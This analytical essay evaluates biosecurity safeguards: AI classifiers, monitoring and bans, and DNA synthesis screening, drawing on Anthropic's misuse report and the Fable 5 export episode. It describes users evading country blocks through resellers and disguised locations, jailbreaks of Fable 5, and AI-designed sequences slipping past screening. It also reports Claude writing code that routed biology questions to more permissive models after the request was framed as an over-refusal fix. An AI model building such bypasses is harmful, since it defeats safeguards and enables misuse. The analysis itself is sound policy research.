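All five biology cases in the September report involved people evading Anthropic's block on certain countries. In most of them, Claude had already given substantial help.

| Research | What raised concern | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A classifier block, then a link to a military research institute | None with the original application; later, editing of research documents |
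| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | A disguised location and an anonymous email address | Weeks of planning and data analysis, on weak models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | An account with links to a banned network of resellers | A complete grant application in about an hour, on Opus 5 |
| Venom molecules, with painkillers among the aims | State support, and paralytic as well as medical targets | A catalog of molecules and a system for optimizing them |
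| Computer redesign of toxins for a national program | Instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague in reports | Research assistance and quarterly progress reports |

The classifier allowed the orthopoxvirus application because the application focused on weakening the virus. It was designed to allow the venom and toxin work. Anthropic takes these cases as proof that a classifier can't be the only safeguard, because expert requests for good and bad purposes look the same. Monitoring can add context about who is asking and from where.

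Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised users' locations, but the platform's operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner services that store no record of what users ask, where very little can be monitored. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the job as a fix for over-refusals.

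Anthropic writes in the report's introduction that it disrupted the activity in each case. That is true if disruption means closing accounts, but a reader could easily think the work stopped, when in fact the chikungunya research continued. Anthropic deserves some credit on test 6 for publishing the details that correct this impression.

The researchers' intentions remain unknown in all five cases. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and withholds the names of countries and institutions in case exposure puts them in danger. Its suspicion rests partly on concealment, which is weak evidence because people in a blocked country have to hide their location to use Claude for anything. The requests for vague descriptions of toxins are harder to explain that way, though a scientist protecting unpublished results might also make them. A wider search found about 35 research efforts in 30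 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin accounts because of the users' locations, not the biology they were working on. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule. So the bans don't show that monitoring can distinguish dangerous biology from legitimate biology, and its results on test 2 remain unknown.

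The five cases also provide almost no evidence about the lone novice whom the classifier is supposed to stop. Everyone in them had training, and several had institutional backing or a reseller to replace lost accounts. A ban might set an isolated beginner back further, especially partway through a long project. Monitoring can still alert governments and rival companies to a research program they didn't know about, which the other safeguards can't do. It is not public whether any government or company acted on the warnings.

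For now, monitoring offers partial protection because it provides warnings, but it is a weak barrier to organized groups. Anthropic could strengthen the case for monitoring by publishing how many banned biology users return, how quickly they do so, and what share of flagged accounts turn out to be harmless. If most banned users return within days, as the chikungunya platform did, bans alone are close to theater against anyone who can buy access from a reseller.

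### Verdicts by setting

| Safeguard and setting | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone, hosted model | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests in a cybersecurity case | Less consistent when the user split up the work | Weak partial protection |
| Refusal training alone, open-weight model | Some models refuse some plain requests | Modest further training removes it | Close to theater if offered as a reason that release is safe |
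| Classifier, leading hosted model | FAR.AI did not defeat Fable 5; a bird flu researcher had to use weak models | A platform sent blocked requests to a competitor's model | Partial protection, mainly against novices |
| Data removal, hosted model | Filtered models lacked the knowledge even under attack, and users can't freely retrain them | Developers publish few details of their filtering | Promising partial protection, unverified |
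| Data removal, open-weight language model | Over ten times the resistance of earlier methods | Fails against retraining combined with supplied documents | Partial protection until someone shares a retrained copy |
| Data removal, open genome model | Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect humans | Researchers partly restored the missing ability | Weak; theater if presented as a solution |
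| Verified access with a strict default | An impostor must pass as a research organization | Insiders and stolen accounts; no published impostor tests | Probable partial protection, untested |
| Monitoring and bans, hosted model | Uncovered a hidden platform serving dozens of researchers | The operator returned within days | Useful warning, weak barrier to organized groups |

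## Whether model safeguards divert attention from physical controls

The estimates so far assume that a safeguard on an AI model leaves other defenses unchanged. Some critics think it weakens them. Money, expert staff and legislators' time are limited, and chatbots attract a lot of all three, while the points where an attacker has to obtain something physical stay weakly guarded. If the critics are right, a classifier could work as its developer says and still leave people less safe, because it took effort away from a stronger control.

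The charge that model safeguards divert attention from physical controls is most serious for made-to-order DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA whether the advice came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, so a check on DNA orders can stop attackers whom no model safeguard reaches. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security. It adds that nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the guide, funds such work and so has an interest in showing that it needs more people.

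Physical controls at the US border are weak too. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

### How DNA synthesis screening works

Scientists first built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. The DNA cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now, according to IFP. Screening is meant to stop a malicious customer from buying such DNA, and it has three parts:

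- **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews the matches.
- **Customer check.** The supplier looks at who is ordering, for example by checking the customer's institution, publications and presence on sanctions lists.
- **Records.** The supplier keeps the order and the sequence, so that investigators can later trace a dangerous product to its source.

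Records matter most when the first two checks fail. A fragment that looks harmless by itself may be part of something dangerous, and without records nobody could connect it to the other fragments.

An order for DNA reveals far more about a customer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. IFP describes a comparison of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, none of which looked as promising as DNA orders. Screening those orders is also fairly cheap. Free software can check the sequences, and one study put the cost of checking a customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $70 to $210 for a typical gene-length order.

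Many suppliers screen voluntarily. The largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members account for most of the world's commercial capacity, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026). But there are roughly 200 gene-length suppliers, and some don't screen at all. The IFP guide describes an order for a short fragment of the Ebola genome that was shipped to a coworking space without any questions. A supplier that doesn't screen saves money, while almost all the benefit of screening goes to other people. It also has little reason to expect trouble, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

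### Where the screening leaks

A refused customer can try another supplier, just as a refused chatbot user can try another model. IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model that follows an attacker from one attempt to the next. The attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or get caught and either face the police or try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent makes almost no difference, but the benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50 to 60 percent. IFP's target is 80 percent.

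A simplified calculation shows why coverage matters. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, their checks catch 90 percent of dangerous ones, and an attacker picks a supplier at random. The attacker has a 28 percent chance of getting the DNA on the first try (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If only 20 percent of suppliers screen, the chance is 82 percent. Even with 80 percent screening, an attacker who could try three times without consequences would succeed about 63 percent of the time. Much of the protection therefore comes from reports to the police, just as much of the protection at an airport checkpoint comes from the risk of arrest.

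Attackers who know which suppliers don't screen would succeed every time, so IFP wants them to be unsure which ones do. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had LoJack, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had it.

Screening would still have gaps even if every supplier did it. An attacker can split an order between companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, adds that a list of known pathogens will miss a new one, that screening on benchtop machines will be hard to make tamper-proof, and that typical screening raises many false alarms, which people must review at some expense.

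In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers exposed another weakness in screening software by using AI protein-design tools to write DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. They tried to change each sequence enough to evade the software while preserving the protein's structure, and perhaps its function. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the software didn't consistently catch the variants. Screening companies fixed their programs before the paper appeared, and in later tests the programs missed only about 3 percent of the problematic sequences, according to Franz.

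The researchers did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so they didn't show that a variant that got through would be toxic. IFP mentions laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, rewritten in a similar way, didn't reliably keep their function. The study showed that the software could be beaten. The repair is a good example of what test 5 requires, but it will need repeating because design tools keep improving. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them.

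The Microsoft study also shows how attention could be diverted within DNA screening itself. Disguising a sequence with AI is an interesting technical problem, and IFP says this draws people to the subject. But where few suppliers screen, an attacker doesn't need to disguise a sequence. IFP would rather extend ordinary screening to more suppliers first.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well current screening works. According to IFP, several studies in which testers posed as malicious customers found it inadequate, but most of those studies are unpublished to avoid revealing the gaps to attackers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He takes this as a sign that very few people are trying, but referrals would also be rare if the few who tried went to a less careful supplier.

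### Neglect that is older than chatbots

To prove diversion, the critics need to show that physical controls would be stronger if people had paid less attention to chatbots. A weakly guarded chokepoint doesn't show this on its own. IFP's count of fewer than 50 people is only weak evidence for it, because IFP gives no earlier count for comparison and doesn't say what potential recruits are doing instead.

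The history of US policy suggests that the neglect has other causes. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps by government and private groups after the poliovirus work of 2002. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and federal guidance followed in 2010, but screening remained voluntary. Attention to chatbots can't have caused that, because ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022.

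Worry about AI helped produce the first federal funding condition on screening. President Biden's executive order on AI directed agencies to make screening a requirement for life-science funding, partly because of risks "potentially made worse by AI", according to an official document quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. The White House science office issued the resulting framework in April 2024 and asked suppliers only to attest that they screened.

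Progress then stalled. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office. The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress and the limits of US jurisdiction among the obstacles to better rules, and neither has much to do with model safeguards.

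The new policy is much stronger than the old one. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that campaigns for wider screening, describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

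The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to comply. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports scientists' comments to *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but pointed out that an attacker could still combine short fragments from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to take back.

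Certification could also help attackers. Grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, and if the list is public, an attacker can work out which ones aren't. IFP warned against public lists for this reason. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of the problem.

An observer could also mistake unrelated budget decisions for diversion. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting about $361 million, more than a third, from BARDA, the federal agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies, but Congress refused. Separately, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew $500 million from the agency's mRNA vaccine projects. The proposed cuts were part of a general drive to reduce spending, and Kennedy's reasons for the vaccine decision didn't depend on AI, but someone who saw only that biodefense was losing money while AI companies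 hired biologists might have connected the two.

Evidence of diversion would include a foundation moving a grant from DNA screening to chatbot testing, or a legislator calling a screening law unnecessary because AI companies already have filters. Diversion is probably most likely in staffing, since AI companies recruit from the same small pool of biosecurity specialists as nonprofits and can pay more. A survey of where those specialists worked before and after 2022 would show how many have moved.

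### AI companies and the campaign for screening

In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. If AI safeguards were crowding out physical controls, one might expect AI executives to present their own filters as sufficient instead. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organized the letter with IFP and introduces it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

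The letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces in full, asks Congress to act in its current session to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. The signatories call the evidence on present-day AI risk "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, but they cite the pace of AI progress as a reason to act urgently. One signatory, NTI's president Christine Wormuth, wrote that voluntary measures "can leave dangerous gaps". She also wants screening to be one of several layers, alongside controls on who can use sensitive tools.

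The letter is good evidence that concern about AI can draw attention toward physical controls, but weaker evidence that AI companies would give anything up for those controls. The executives who signed it gave up almost nothing, and the law they asked for would put its direct costs on DNA suppliers. The suppliers have their own reason to support the law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that skip the checks.

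The main bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), predates the letter. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Unlike the November policy, it would apply to every supplier selling to US customers. It also provides for audits and for tests in which people try to get past the screening. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on August 31 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

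Neither bill had become law by November 12, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The executives' support has not yet produced the law they asked for, which is evidence against a strong claim that their attention leads to protection. But bills with broad support often fail for lack of time, so the delay is only weak evidence about whether model safeguards divert attention from physical controls.

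Critics can also call physical controls theater. Six days after the letter came out, Eryney Marrogi, a medical student with experience in biological engineering, attacked the proposed laws in *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (Marrogi, 2026). He called them "another win for China" in the subtitle. In a note introducing the piece, he agreed that biosecurity is important but wrote that the way leading AI companies were pushing legislation would harm the biotechnology industry.

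A DNA screening law should have to pass the same six tests as a classifier. Whether it passed would depend largely on how many suppliers screened. If most still didn't, officials who presented the law to the public as a solution would be offering security theater. If most did, and independent testers regularly failed to get past their screening, the law would provide partial protection.

### The money for the UK laboratory

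Public spending in Britain offers one way to check the claim that model safeguards divert attention from physical controls. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies are contributing credits and access to their models, not cash. A pound of credit may cost a company much less than a pound to provide, and the lab can't use it to hire a virologist, so the £300 million total overstates what the lab can spend.

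Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures on top of the £100 million for the lab, and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, whose work covers many risks besides biology. The biosecurity program got £165 million of public money, more than the institute did. In this case the government used concern about AI as a reason to spend more on defenses outside the model.

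Most of that money, however, won't guard the chokepoints where attackers need materials. The laboratory's first priorities are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help after a release, whatever its cause, but neither stops an attacker from buying DNA. The British figures are evidence against the claim that AI drains money from biosecurity as a whole, but not against the narrower claim that chokepoints get too little of it. Guarding them wouldn't necessarily cost much. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

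In July 2026, the US government also banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which could, for example, make a biological agent more harmful or easier to transmit. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) describes new reviews and penalties that apply across federally funded life science. So officials tightened laboratory rules in the same year that AI safeguards were getting heavy news coverage.

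### When a small measure lowers support for a larger one

Diversion can also work through public opinion, an effect researchers have tested experimentally in climate policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, studied a carbon tax, which would cut emissions a lot but impose visible costs, and a "nudge" that would enroll households in green energy unless they opted out. The nudge would cut emissions less and cost little. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax.

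The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much. In line with this, the effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, while support for the nudge didn't fall.

A classifier could have the same effect on a DNA screening law if voters or legislators believed that AI companies had already dealt with the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because a carbon tax raises everyone's bills, whereas screening adds a small cost to orders that most people never place. A cheaper alternative may therefore be less tempting. Also, the experiments measured support, and a fall in support doesn't reduce a law's chance of passing by the same amount.

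Researchers could easily run a similar experiment on biosecurity. They could ask one group whether they support mandatory DNA screening, and ask a second group the same question after showing them a company's announcement of a new biology classifier. A third group would see the announcement with a plain statement that the classifier stops some novices, doesn't affect other companies' models and doesn't check DNA orders. If support were lower in the second group than in the other two, the problem would be the company's claims, which the company could fix without weakening the classifier.

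### How much diversion would cancel the benefit

Suppose a model safeguard removes 10 percent of a risk, and a physical control would remove 50 percent of the same risk if the government adopted it. The safeguard also lowers the chance of adoption by d. The expected loss from diversion is d × 50 percent, so diversion cancels the benefit when

d = 10% ÷ 50% = 0.20

If the safeguard cuts the control's chance of adoption from 60 to 40 percent, the two effects cancel out. A larger cut leaves people less safe than they would be without the safeguard.

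The break-even point is somewhat lower if the two measures overlap, because the safeguard then removes 10 percent of the risk that remains after the physical control. If the control initially had a 50 percent chance of adoption, lowering that chance by about 17 percentage points would cancel the safeguard's benefit.

Diverting attention to model safeguards may delay a physical control without preventing it. A safeguard that removes 10 percent of the risk each year for five years has the same total effect as a control that removes 50 percent for one year, so delaying the control by 12 months would cancel the safeguard's benefit. The replacement of the US framework came 15 months late, which would have been long enough to cancel that benefit if model safeguards had caused the delay and the new policy removed half the risk. However, the evidence points to other causes, and a policy limited to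 federal grantees may remove much less than half.

Before a safeguard can be compared with a physical control, the share of AI-added risk that the safeguard removes has to be converted into a share of total risk. In Righetti's scenario without safeguards, AI accounts for about 85 percent of total risk. The table applies that figure to two of the earlier illustrative safeguards and adds the 10 percent example. The physical control removes 50 percent in each case.

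| Model safeguard | Share of total risk removed | Loss in chance of adoption that cancels it | Delay over five years that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, but easy to replace with another model | about 4% | about 8.5 points | about 5 months |
| The 10 percent example | 10% | 20 points | 12 months |
| Leaky, but hard to replace | about 38% | about 77 points | about 46 months |

The objection that model safeguards divert attention from physical controls is strongest against safeguards that are already close to theater. A safeguard that does little can cause net harm by diverting a small amount of attention, while one that removes a large share of the risk would do so only if it almost eliminated the physical control's prospects.

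Nobody has measured d for any AI safeguard, and the 50 percent figure is only an assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey can't provide a better figure because it estimated the combined effect of AI safeguards and mandatory screening. Even the sign of d is uncertain, because worry about AI contributed to the first US funding condition and to the executives' letter, and so may have made physical controls more likely. If a safeguard and the publicity around it raised the chance that physical controls are adopted by 10 percentage points, that would remove another 5 percent of the risk on average, in addition to the 10 percent that the safeguard removes directly.

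## What safeguards signal to regulators, attackers and rival developers

News of a safeguard can change what people do even if the safeguard stops nobody. A regulator may drop a planned inspection, someone tempted to build a weapon may decide against it, and a rival company may install its own filter. Each is responding to a signal, meaning a statement or action from which people infer something they can't observe directly. How much they should infer depends on how difficult or damaging it would have been for a developer whose safeguard didn't work to send the same signal.

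### What makes a signal informative

A developer knows more about its safeguard than outsiders do and profits if they think well of it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article on international politics, explains that people can't credibly reveal private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. The remedy is to make exaggeration costly. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a paper about AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another, expresses this as c > g, where c is the cost of overclaiming and g is what the overclaimer gains. If claims cost nothing, reliable and unreliable providers make the same ones, buyers learn nothing from them, and investment in reliability earns no return.

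An expensive step is evidence of real protection only if it costs more for a developer without that protection. Suppose a good reputation for safety is worth $20 million to any developer, and a published failure would cost $50 million. Outside testers would defeat a good safeguard 20 percent of the time and a poor one 90 percent of the time. Inviting them has an expected cost of $10 million for the developer with the good safeguard and $45 million for the developer with the poor one, so only the first gains by inviting them. But if the contract lets developers hide bad results, inviting testers costs the developer with the poor safeguard nothing. If the testers get so little time that they defeat the poor safeguard only 30 percent of the time, its developer expects to lose $15 million and will invite them too.

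| Signal | Cost to a developer with a poor safeguard | Cost to a developer with a good one | What outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported refusal rate | Almost none, since it can write easy test questions | Almost none | Very little |
| Outside test, published whatever the result | A high risk of public failure | A lower risk | How well the safeguard held up in that test |
| Release delayed for a fixed time | Lost sales | About the same lost sales | Willingness to give up money |
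| Release delayed until the safeguard passes an outside test | A long wait | A short wait | Both willingness and some protection |

The launch of Fable 5 shows how an outside test can add to a company's account. On June 9, 2026, launch day, AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted that his cybersecurity team had built a jailbreak in a few hours that extracted malicious answers to single questions. Two more days of work extended it to some multi-step tasks, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, because Davies claimed only "substantial progress" toward a universal one. But someone who read only Anthropic's statement wouldn't have learned how quickly the testers got partial results.

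Delay is harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* attributes the decision to the model's cybersecurity abilities. Withholding a model costs sales, but it suggests, if anything, that the developer doesn't yet have safeguards it trusts. Anthropic ended the delay in June, when it declared its improved safeguards "robust enough for a general release" based on its own assessment.

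OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, though not over biology in particular. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, however long the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that there is no guarantee that OpenAI or Anthropic will do so.

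CSET sorts costly signals partly by when the sender bears the cost. A public promise harms the sender only if the sender breaks it, a testing laboratory costs money at the start, and continuing verification costs money for as long as it lasts. Anthropic's rule that it would keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks was a continuing cost. In June the company described the rule as a real cost in its dealings with customers. By September, it was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it could offer a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anyone who took the rule as evidence of monitoring in June would have had to check three months later which customers it still covered.

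### How regulators could become complacent

A regulator with a small staff has good reason to accept a company's figures, and the present system makes that easy. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often decide what outside evaluators may test, and that nothing requires companies to act on the findings. Audit laws and the White House accord of September 2026 may change some of this.

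Percentages can mislead officials because they sound like measures of overall safety. After fixing a weakness in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique that exploited it in over 99 percent of cases. The figure describes one technique, but a hurried official could take it to mean that the classifier stops 99 percent of all attacks. Even stopping that many might not be enough in biology. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "99 percent or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient for biological safeguards, according to Futurism.

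If regulators became complacent after a company announced a safeguard, they might shrink their own testing program, repeat the company's figure in an official document without checking it, or do nothing when somebody published a way past the safeguard. Researchers could look for complacency by comparing how often an agency tests developers that advertise biology safeguards with how often it tests developers that have similar models but don't advertise safeguards. The lack of a law is weak evidence of complacency by itself, since governments have many other reasons not to regulate AI.

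So far US officials don't look especially complacent about the leading models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's account of their conclusion. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and staff to help with testing.

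People who advise governments don't seem reassured either. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for government review of new models in place of voluntary consultations. It also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. The survey doesn't show how regulators behave, but it gives little reason to think safeguards have persuaded everyone that the problem is solved.

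If a safeguard turned out to stop nobody, regulators would still benefit from the pre-release access to models, working contacts at the company and assessment of the model's capabilities that came with it. The assessment may be right even if the safeguard is useless. But if regulators had let the company sell the model because of the safeguard, they would lose their reason for doing so. They might also distrust the next company's accurate claim, in which case honest developers would gain less from investing in protection.

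### The alarm claim and the Fable 5 directive

The anonymous biologist who criticized Fable 5's biology block has the opposite worry, that strong claims about biological risk invite governments to overreach. The biologist's guest post, published by Cremieux, cites an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for government power to block dangerous models. It also notes that the United States once regulated cryptography as a munition. The biologist fears that officials might impose the biology restrictions from Fable 5's launch on every future model.

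The post appeared after the US government had acted against Fable 5. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the less restricted version, Mythos 5. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes, according to SecureBio. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

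The order concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details, but later attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic is not the only source for this explanation, since SiliconANGLE relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Amazon finding had alarmed the Commerce Department. Biology does not appear as a reason in any of these accounts.

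The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, but the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce".

Officials in this episode were reacting to a reported failure of a cybersecurity safeguard, so it can't show that announcing biological safeguards provokes excessive control. It does lend some support to the more modest claim that a developer's warnings can affect how officials respond to a failure. Anthropic had spent two months telling people that Mythos-class models were unusually dangerous in cybersecurity, and officials who believed it had reason to take a small bypass seriously. The biologist also sees the directive as a cybersecurity matter that Anthropic partly brought on itself, and fears a repeat in biology.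 However, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials may have been worried about the most capable models in general, whatever Anthropic had said about its own.

In biology, the US government has so far cooperated rather than cracked down. After Anthropic's public warnings about Fable 5, officials worked with the company on its access program for vetted scientists. A few months of cooperation can't rule out a later crackdown, particularly if someone publishes a serious biological jailbreak.

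Alarm can also lead to security theater. According to Anthropic, every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, blocking that demonstration with the new classifier removed almost no risk, because an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but outsiders can repeat its comparison on the other models.

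Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure. A similar scale for biology would give regulators a better basis for deciding whether to act than a headline about a jailbreak.

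### Attackers: deterrence and advertisement

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published in June 2025, describes monitoring for biological misuse across all products that use its most advanced models. Human reviewers are involved, and misuse could lead to account suspension and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. Announcements like this may deter people who never test whether the monitoring works, much as a dummy security camera can deter a thief. Schneier defends some security theater because it calms people who are more frightened than they need to be, which is a different benefit from deterrence.

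A threat to call the police works best on people the police can reach. It probably does little to deter the state-linked researchers in Anthropic's September report, who "routinely evade our access controls", as Bettelheim and Owens quote the company. A frightened novice might also move the project to an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody is watching. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's similar measures for its ChatGPT agent but added that their real test was still to come.

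A developer could measure part of the deterrent effect by experiment. When its classifier blocked a biology question, the developer could show a random half of users a notice that human reviewers may read the conversation and report it, then compare how many people in each half reworded the question. Almost all of these users would be innocent, so the result would be only a rough guide to how an attacker might react.

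Public warnings about a weapon can also make people want it. The best-known evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent on April 15, 1999, to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul, which the seller claimed had come from Atif's office. After reading most of a book on biological and chemical weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by warning again and again that they were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

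*Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggests he may have had in mind a television appearance by the US defense secretary, William Cohen, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of Cohen with the bag.

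Al-Qaeda also had other reasons to be interested. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated its interest in such weapons to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Osama bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. In a manuscript cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, a purported member of al-Qaeda's leadership council wrote that the group first wanted such weapons to deter the United States. Al-Zawahiri may have been right about what drew his attention to biology in particular, but al-Qaeda might well have looked into it anyway.

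The program achieved little. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought recruiting a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, but the Pakistani microbiologist he recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The microbiologist's replacement had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar after the US-led invasion in 2001.

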